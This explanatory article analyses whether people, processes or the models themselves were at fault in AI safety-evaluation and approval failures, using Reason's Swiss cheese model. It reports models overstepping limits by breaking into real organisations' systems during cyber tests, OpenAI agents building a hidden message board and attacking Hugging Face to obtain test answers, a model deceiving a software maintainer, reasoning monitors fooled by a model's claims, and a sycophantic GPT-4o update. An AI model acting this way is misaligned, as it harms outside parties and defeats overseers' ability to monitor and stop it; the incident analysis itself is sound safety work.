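# Individual and systemic explanations of errors in AI safety evaluation and sign-off

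## What does it mean to blame a person or a process for an evaluation error?

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to inform a decision about its training, use or release. That decision takes the form of a sign-off, a recorded approval from a named person or body that lets a test, training run or release go ahead. Both the evaluation and the sign-off can go wrong. For example, an evaluator may run a suitable test in the wrong setting, and an executive may then approve the model based on the result.

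People tend to explain such an event in one of two ways. Individual attribution explains a failure mainly by what a particular person did or failed to do. Systemic attribution explains it mainly by the conditions and processes people worked under, such as a deadline, a shortage of staff or a badly designed form. The distinction comes from the study of accidents in fields like medicine, aviation and nuclear power, and is decades older than the testing of AI models.

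### The path from test to approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the path inside one company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, so details may change.

The process begins with a risk threshold. For each area it tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research), OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how severe harm could happen, and names the level of ability at which the risk rises meaningfully. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "High" if, for example, it can automatically carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target. How much harm counts as severe is also a choice. The 2025 framework describes it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of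 dollars in damage. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, the risks in scope include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

Staff then design tests to estimate whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI calls the automated ones Scalable Evaluations and decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached it. The designers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, along with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), because a determined attacker would try to get the most out of the model. Engineers also prepare the test environment, the computer system the model works in during the test, which should have no connection to real systems. Evaluators then run the tests.

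OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better techniques may later draw out more, and it uses "holistic judgment" to interpret the results. Staff put the scores, and any reasons to doubt them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a Deep Dive, meaning further evidence such as attacks on the model by human experts or an assessment by a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer). If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report on the model's protections and the remaining risk.

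The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on reasoned arguments about risk, which it publishes in Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to choose the directors, must approve a report if the decision to proceed depends partly on how little the model adds to existing risk. When fewer tests are fixed in advance, more of the errors an evaluator can make are errors of judgement rather than breaches of a rule.

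### Errors, non-compliance and what lies behind them

An error is an action that fails to achieve what the person intended. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a sound plan. In a slip, the person does something other than what they meant to do, and in a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. Non-compliance, which safety science calls a violation, is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, whether or not the person meant harm. Its motives range from convenience to recklessness.

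The examples below are invented. They place one failure at each step of the path.

| Step | Possible failure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The threat model omits a plausible route to harm, so no threshold covers it | Mistake |
| Designing the test | The designer scores one answer per question, although an attacker would take many and keep the best | Mistake |
| Preparing the environment | An engineer means to block all outgoing traffic and mistypes the address range | Slip |
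| Running the test | The evaluator forgets to load the version of the model that does not refuse | Lapse |
| Reading the results | An analyst takes a low score as proof that the model lacks the ability | Mistake |
| Reporting | The author knowingly leaves out a limitation that the rules require, to avoid a delay | Non-compliance |
| Advisory review | The reviewers agree to come back to an odd result and never do | Lapse |
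| Decision | The approver allows customers to retrain the model, wrongly believing that the Safeguards Report covers this | Mistake |

Something close to the design failure has happened at Anthropic. The page where the company logs changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review from October 2024, in which it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as "best-of-N", which means sampling several answers and keeping the best. The same review shows how unclear it can be what counts as non-compliance. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days after the end of a three-month interval. It said that the delay had produced better tests and that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic was judging its own lateness, but reading the rule rigidly would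 hardly have improved the tests.

The kinds of error in the table describe what one person thought and did. We can also distinguish causes by when they arose. The active failure is the error or non-compliance closest in time to the bad outcome. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing, incentives or procedure that already existed and made the active failure more likely or more harmful. In *Human error*, a short article for doctors in the medical journal BMJ, the psychologist James Reason (2000) says that latent conditions have two effects. They create circumstances that provoke errors, such as time pressure, understaffing and fatigue, and they leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as unworkable procedures and untrustworthy alarms.

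The difference matters to anyone who runs a testing programme, because nobody can predict which address an engineer will mistype, but a manager can notice in advance that no one checks the address range. Reason also observes that latent conditions result from decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers, and that those decisions were not necessarily mistakes. For example, a team of four evaluators may be large enough for two releases a year but far too small for ten.

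### Reason's two approaches

Reason used these ideas to contrast two ways of managing error. The person approach attributes an unsafe act to the forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or recklessness of the person who committed it, so its remedies include discipline, retraining, warning posters and more written procedures. The system approach assumes that people are fallible and that errors will occur even in the best organisations. It treats errors as consequences of upstream conditions, and its remedies change those conditions or add defences. On this view, an accident investigation should establish how and why the defences failed, rather than who made the mistake.

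Reason grants that the person approach, which blames the individual, is emotionally satisfying, legally convenient, and useful to managers who want to keep the institution out of the matter. He argues against it because the best people sometimes make the worst mistakes, and because mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, so the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. An organisation that removes the person but keeps the circumstances should therefore expect the error again. Reason adds that people report errors only where they trust the organisation to separate blameless from blameworthy acts (a just culture), and that without reports nobody finds the pattern.

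To support the claim that most unsafe acts are not egregious, he cites a finding from aviation maintenance, where assessors judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. That figure comes from one trade and depends on what the assessors counted as blameless, so it can't serve as an estimate for AI evaluators.

The system approach recognizes that individuals' actions contribute to errors. In Reason's account of the Chernobyl disaster, operators set off the explosion by violating plant procedures and switching off one safety system after another. He also describes a Soviet nuclear industry with no culture of reporting mishaps, which had deprived everyone of earlier warnings. He criticizes investigators who stop once they have identified what the operators did wrong.

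Reason explained how defences fail by comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of protection, such as an alarm, a trained person or a procedure. Every slice has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through. In AI testing, the slices might be the review before the run, the network block around the test environment, the evaluator's check of that block, and the monitoring during the run.

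The Swiss cheese picture became a common language among safety professionals, but its main weakness is that it shows an accident as a straight line. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it as a chain-of-event model, together with Heinrich's dominoes of the 1930s, in which one falling piece knocks over the next. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* calls it a complex linear model. The drawing shows a hazard passing through separate layers, with little to suggest that the layers affect one another. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the model as drawing attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, with holes that align by chance.

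In an organisation, the holes may align because they share a cause. Suppose three checks each miss one error in ten. If they fail independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If a single deadline makes all three checkers careless on the same evening, the rate can approach one in ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The criticism applies more to the drawing than to Reason's text, since he says plainly that conditions such as time pressure provoke errors and that management decisions create holes. But people use the drawing, and the review of accident models warns that the model an investigator adopts shapes what the investigation finds. An investigator looking for the missing slice may recommend a fourth check and leave the deadline unchanged.

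### Cause, answerability and prevention

When people argue about whether a person or a process was to blame for an error, they usually confuse three questions: what caused the error, who is accountable for it, and what change would prevent it from happening again.

Cause is a matter of fact, and an event has many causes. An act or condition is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Answerability means having to explain what happened and bear the consequences, and it depends on roles, duties and what people knew. Organisations assign much of it in advance. Under OpenAI's governance framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European code, even if no director of either company ever took part in a test. To prevent a similar error, people look for something that somebody can change without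 too much expense or effort. It may be a minor cause, and the person able to change it may have done nothing wrong.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A developer plans a cyber evaluation in which a model will attack dummy servers in a closed test environment. Before the run, the evaluator must check that the environment has no route to the internet, which takes forty minutes, and then tick a box marked "isolation verified" on an electronic form. The form doesn't require a log, a screenshot or a second person's name. On the evening of the deadline, the evaluator ticks the box without running the check and starts the test. Two weeks earlier, an engineer had accidentally left a network route open. During the run, the model finds the route and breaks into a real company's server.

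The individual explanation is that the evaluator knew the rule, knew she had not done the check, and recorded it as done. Nobody told her to. She could have written to tell her manager that the results would be an hour late. If she had run the check, she would have found the open route.

The systemic explanation is that the developer asked for a safety check, left no time for it, and then built a form on which a false tick looks the same as a true one. *Tackling medication errors* lists time pressure and rushing among the common precursors of error in health care, and they probably affect software testers too. The route stayed open for two weeks because no other step in the process checked for it. If the form had required the check's output, the evaluator would have had to run the check or forge a log, and forging a log is a much bigger step than falsely ticking a box.

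Both explanations are true. Each identifies a necessary cause of the model getting out, and they conflict only if one is treated as the full explanation. How much weight each deserves is partly an empirical matter. If the records show that evaluators skipped the check in thirty of the last forty runs, this evaluator's character explains very little. If her colleagues ran it thirty-nine times out of forty under similar deadlines, the form is still weak, but her conduct needs its own explanation. An investigator would also have to establish what she believed. The tick would have been a lapse if she had thought she had already run the check, and a mistake if she had thought the launch software ran it automatically. The form would look the same in each case, so the investigator would depend heavily on her willingness to talk.

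The evaluator is answerable for the false entry, but other people are answerable too. The head of evaluations is answerable for the deadline and for a form that accepts a tick as proof. Whoever signed off the run is answerable for the approval, even if they couldn't have known about the skipped check. How severely to treat each of them is a separate question, which depends on their intent, what they knew and what choices they had.

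The most useful preventive change is probably for the developer to have the launch software test the isolation itself and block the run if the test fails. That would protect the next run regardless of who launches it, and it would be worth doing even if the evaluator deserved dismissal. If the developer dismissed her but kept the form, her successor would face the same checkbox and the same deadline. Sometimes, though, removing someone from the work does help prevent errors. If she had falsified other records too, taking her off safety work would remove a risk that changing one form could not.

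The systemic explanation also involves people, because somebody designed the form and somebody set the deadline. "The process failed" often means that other individuals made decisions earlier and higher up. An inquiry that blames only the process can excuse them as completely as one that blames only the evaluator. But they may have had good reasons for their decisions. If the developer introduced the form when its evaluations consisted of written questions, with no servers for a model to attack, a tick may have been enough.

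## Who or what was at fault in the AI testing incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models had broken into the computers of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in which evaluators ask a model to attack a practice target. Many of the cases came from tests by one outside evaluator, Irregular, whose test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. In the best-known case, at OpenAI, the models got out of an environment that staff had tested and believed to be closed. An internal team had first seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier.

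In both cases, the model could be at fault, as well as a person or a process. It worked out its own steps towards the target and went further than anyone had asked.

### The tests that Irregular ran

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, tests models for developers before release. It has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In the tests at issue, the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag.

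A misconfiguration had left the environment open to the internet, and the prompts made this worse. Anthropic found that in all four cases it has described, the prompt stated as fact that the model had no internet access ("you have none") and did not list the systems that were in scope. In one exercise, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company. A model that found the connection therefore had a false description of its environment and no instruction about where to stop.

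Anthropic did not notice its incidents when they happened. It reviewed its evaluations only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, checking 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which a model had reached the systems of a real organisation. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), quoting that report, counts six runs in total, four of which affected the same organisation, and dates the earliest incident to April.

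Anthropic's review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

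Irregular said in August that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all came from one fault in the test environment, and that no model had escaped from a sealed sandbox. Meta learned of its case from Irregular. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Google has since disclosed an incident in a test that Irregular oversaw.

That article reports that in November 2026 Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure. He said that because of a misunderstanding, staff had not set up the isolation guards as intended for those tests. He added that the models had not defeated any safeguard and that Irregular had fixed the problem the same day.

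Lahav's explanation combines an individual's error with one condition that made it more likely. He did not say who had misunderstood whom, what the deadline was, or whether a second person was supposed to check the settings. Without those facts, nobody outside Irregular can tell whether the error was a slip, a lapse or a mistake. Bloomberg notes that he has disclosed few technical details, and that an 11,000-word essay he published in August did not address them either.

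The same-day repair shows only that the setting was easy to change once someone knew about it. Anthropic's incidents date back to January, and Anthropic found the first of them in July. If a single fault caused them all, it went unnoticed for about half a year. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching the network traffic would have had time to stop it. Experts interviewed by CNBC made the same point, according to Globes.

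Anthropic's explanation focuses on this failure to notice. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It says it should also have had explicit boundaries in the prompt, a procedure for verifying that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

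In terms of Reason's Swiss cheese model, Lahav described a hole in one slice, and Anthropic described the absence of other slices behind it. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on who could have prevented the incidents. Lahav's account implies that Irregular could have, while Anthropic's implies that Anthropic could have too, by asking for proof of isolation before it let a partner run an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic says, correctly, that its internal security was not a contributing factor, since the models never had to break out of an Anthropic system. But this is a narrow defence. In the same post, Anthropic concedes that the company-wide security drive it began in April overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

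Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it asks every such partner to accept. Before each evaluation, the partner should verify that the environment is closed and have the model try to get out under close supervision. It should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. During the run, a monitor should alert a human and end the exercise if the model leaves the permitted scope. Partners should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. A claim can turn out to be false, as it did here, and leave a model that discovers this without guidance, while an instruction still applies when the connection is open.

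These rules address the process. Anthropic also identified two failures in the model's behaviour, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Irregular did not identify any such failures in its explanation.

### What OpenAI's staff knew and decided

The OpenAI case involved more decisions by more people, and the company has published a fuller record of them. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it applies to released models. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

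The models ran as agents, meaning that software let each copy act on its own over many steps. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They began to use it as a message board, and later used it to reach the internet.

This behaviour started during training. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The significance of this did not get through to the people who would later lead the incident response. Training continued, and the research model behind most of the July activity was trained while both the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later examined one of that model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication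 had risen sharply as training went on. Missing this signal therefore lost time and left in place a condition that probably made the model more likely to behave this way again.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

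Anyone who wanted to blame an individual for the Hugging Face incident would probably start with this advice, which was a mistake rather than a slip or a lapse. The responders had correctly diagnosed the problem two weeks before the agents broke into another company, but they let the run continue.

The on-call staff have a reasonable defence, however. ExploitGym asks models to attack computers, so staff may have thought that traffic resembling an attack was the test working as designed. OpenAI has since set out to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run, which suggests that the on-call staff had no clear rule to apply. To judge them fairly, an investigator would need to know whether they knew about the internet access in May, whether they had the authority to stop the evaluation, and what would have been lost by stopping it. OpenAI has not published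 this information.

Heavy use by the agents made the package service unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness, and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. The leaders of incident detection and response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand the significance of the communication between agents.

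By then, staff had identified the message board at least twice, in late May and on 27 June, so the company had the information, but the people making the decision in July did not. Individual error is a hard way to explain this, because each group dealt sensibly enough with the part of the problem it saw. A leader who saw only the July outage knew of a compromised server and a repair. The two earlier findings would have given that leader good reason to ask why the models kept doing this.

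On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations, which was in effect a sign-off. The repair had removed only one weakness, but the decision rested on the belief that it had removed the danger. Shortly after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test.

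Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another security alert, about unusual account activity connected with the package service, led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI connected the alert with the break-in on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

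OpenAI published two accounts of these events on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have. By writing "should", OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short of a standard, not only that things might have gone better. That wording fits the record better, since staff had seen the forbidden internet access six weeks before the break-in.

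The technical report also describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This resembles the picture of holes that happen to line up, but OpenAI's own evidence counts against it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with a hard or impossible task kept working, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the environment and find the board, so the three conditions reinforced one another. Agents had also got out in May and June, so the July incident is unlikely to be a coincidence.

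### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI has isolated its test environments more strictly, but the changes most relevant to the human decisions affect what happens after someone notices a problem.

The company is writing escalation triggers that sort model behaviour by severity and set the response each level requires. The behaviours include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The company is also specifying which teams must take part in a response, and clarifying who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders, or approve a restart. The last of these covers the decision of 7 July.

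OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read the models' written reasoning and actions in a much larger share of training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It is also building software that would terminate an evaluation if the people paged do not respond, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

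The 30-minute rule makes pausing the run the default after a severe alert, unless responders can show that the alert was false. On 27 June, the run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. The alert was not false, so under the new rule they should have paused the run, provided that the system had classed the alert as severe. The rule would not have helped in late May, when a team noticed the problem without a page from a monitor. The triggers therefore also need to cover what employees notice, and OpenAI says that they will.

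The people on call still have to decide, at night and within half an hour, whether an alert is a false alarm. Frequent false alarms would also interrupt legitimate research and tempt staff to dismiss alerts quickly. Automatic termination avoids part of this problem, but OpenAI has only planned it. Older industries have studied in detail how measures like these rank against stronger kinds of corrective action.

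OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI drew on hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors it used to study the behaviour, so the claim may overstate how well the system would have worked. The company actually had much more than a day's warning, and better detection would have mattered only if somebody had then stopped the run.

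### The model as a third candidate for fault

Investigators normally treat faulty equipment as part of the process. An AI model fits that category less well than a server does, because two models in the same badly sealed environment can behave very differently: one may find an open connection and stop, while another may use it to attack a stranger's computer. If a different model would have done no harm in the same environment, the tested model's dispositions were a cause of the harm in the same sense that a missing check was.

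A fault in the model doesn't make the model answerable. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but a model holds no post and has no duties assigned to it by agreement. Finding fault in the model therefore leads back to the people and procedures that trained and approved it, and to the defects that Anthropic has found in its own training environments.

Anthropic changed its mind about how much of the fault lay in the model. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

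The main evidence comes from resampling. Researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change the evidence in front of it, and see whether it acts differently. The results varied by model:

- **Claude Mythos 5** kept taking offensive actions when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, even though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, which saw the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to judge that the system was real.
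- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- **An unnamed internal research model** tested whether its surroundings were real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped once it had realised its error. On most of the reruns it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

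The balance of fault differs between incidents. A prompt that clearly stated the scope might well have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, so more of the fault there lies with whoever designed the test. A clearer prompt would probably have helped less with Mythos 5.

Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and tested other models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The choice of model mattered, but a 30% rate would still be far too high for an evaluator to rely on the model's restraint. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

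Another case makes it harder to blame configuration for all of the incidents. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber evaluation of Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). In one run, it targeted an unrelated software project and tried to deceive the developer who maintained it. The developer refused, and the attempt failed.

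Anthropic and AISI published their analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the episode from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, against 0 to 13% for three other models. Infobae adds that Mythos 5 was far less likely to begin if an explicit warning of harm to real people was inserted before the attack started. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this momentum, meaning that the model's notes on its earlier progress seemed to confirm that its approach was legitimate. A warning in the prompt may therefore prevent an attack from starting, but someone outside the model has to be able to stop an attack already under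 way.

AISI had deliberately opened the connection and switched off Anthropic's filters to measure the model's full ability, so people still made the decisions that exposed outsiders to risk. Whether those decisions were errors is debatable. Bloomberg reports that AISI and Lahav both think controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking skills.

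Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the idea of a rogue model. In remarks about the OpenAI incident quoted by Governance Intelligence, he argues that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed its prompt. He is right about the safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. But the agents went well beyond their instructions, since no one had told them to attack Hugging Face. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised but pursued the goal anyway, while some other agents declined to take part.

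The parties' accounts divide the fault as follows.

| Account | People | Process | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, November | An error in setting up the isolation | Time pressure and a misunderstanding | No fault claimed |
| Anthropic, July | A misconfiguration at its partner | The main explanation: closer to an operational failure | Appeared to mistake real targets for simulated ones |
| Anthropic, August and September | No individual singled out | One layer of defence, little live monitoring, misleading prompts | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
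| OpenAI, August | No individual singled out, though the on-call advice is on record | Safeguards missing from internal tests, slow escalation | Cheating, persistence, unauthorised communication, goals taken from other agents |

Each company had an interest in its own version. Irregular sells testing, so a configuration error it has already fixed hurts its business less than a general weakness in how it works would. A story about a misaligned model embarrasses a developer, but it can also draw attention away from a manager's decision or a missing procedure. Anthropic's change of mind deserves some credit because it moved blame towards the company's own product and was supported by experiments. But Anthropic has also used the findings to argue for its policy of slowing the development of advanced AI, so the revision was not entirely against its interests.

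A flaw in the model can also undermine a fix to the testing process. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors also accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated, so both would have failed for the same reason, a common-cause failure. Separate live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

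### Who investigated, and what they could examine

OpenAI led the investigation of its own incident and hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate the findings. METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, independently reviewed the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August.

OpenAI limited that review to 7–13 July, from the day the evaluations resumed to the last day of the Hugging Face intrusion. This excluded the observation in late May, the advice of 27 June, the repair, and the six days before the alert of 19 July. The review also covered the models' alignment, not how staff had handled the warnings. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account for most of the human decisions in this case, and OpenAI says it is still examining the practices behind them.

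According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR's questions include what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether something in its training explains the misbehaviour. Such an inquiry would reveal a lot about the model, but to explain why a person on call let a run continue, investigators would also need to interview staff and read internal messages from the time.

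Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, comes closer to allowing that. METR can examine transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The two sides can extend the agreement beyond its initial eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns the company's use of AI to speed up its own research. That report is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

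## How have errors in approving AI models and training been explained?

An approval can go wrong even when the tests ran as planned. Someone reads the results, or never looks for them, and lets a model or training run go ahead when it should not. Such a decision leaves fewer technical traces than a break-in, so outsiders depend heavily on the developer's account. They can check that account by comparing it with the remedy. A company that blames an employee and then rebuilds its process either doubts that the employee was the main problem or finds the process easier to change.

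### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In response, staff changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

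OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the evidence available before the launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did the A/B test, which measured how a small number of users reacted to the new version. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

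The contrary evidence came from expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Whoever made the decision had to weigh good quantitative results against the testers' vague unease. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it, and a week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

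Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone broke a rule or forgot a step, so the error was a mistake. How bad a mistake it was depends on how often OpenAI's testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, which OpenAI did not say. Overruling them was reasonable if they have doubts about most releases, but if they rarely do, their doubts were a good reason to delay the release. Willison (2025) sees trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers as the biggest failure.

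The systemic explanation is stronger, because the A/B test shared a weakness with the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it could favour agreeable answers too. A more sceptical executive could have held the update back, but a closer reading of the A/B results would probably not have revealed the sycophancy.

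Staff had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts. That explained how the model became sycophantic, but not why OpenAI approved it. The 2 May account explained the approval, and its remedies closely match the causes it gave. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation, so it undertook to add one. It had given the testers' doubts too little weight, so it committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early phase in which interested users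 could give direct feedback.

OpenAI did not say how much unease among testers is enough to stop a launch, or who may stop it. The next person to decide will be formally allowed to act on a vague doubt, but will still have to choose between that doubt and favourable metrics.

### Changes that bypassed the reviewers

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reviewers apparently never saw two decisions that went wrong, both about the system prompt of its chatbot Grok (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). In one case, in February 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt to shield Musk and Donald Trump after Grok had been naming them as leading sources of misinformation on the social network X. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI attributed the change to a former OpenAI employee.

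On 14 May, Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the change violated its policies and whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review. xAI did not name the person or, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, say what had happened to the staff involved.

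If xAI's account is right, this was non-compliance rather than misjudgment, since no reviewer was given evidence to assess. xAI nevertheless promised changes to the process, including checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub.

Such a barrier is a sensible response to someone bypassing a review, since it works whatever that person's motives were. But it also weakens the individual explanation. If one employee could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions in the middle of the night, the gap in the controls existed before that employee used it. xAI had already had a warning in February, three months before another change reached the public. Mentioning the earlier culprit's previous employer did not explain why one person's change could reach the public.

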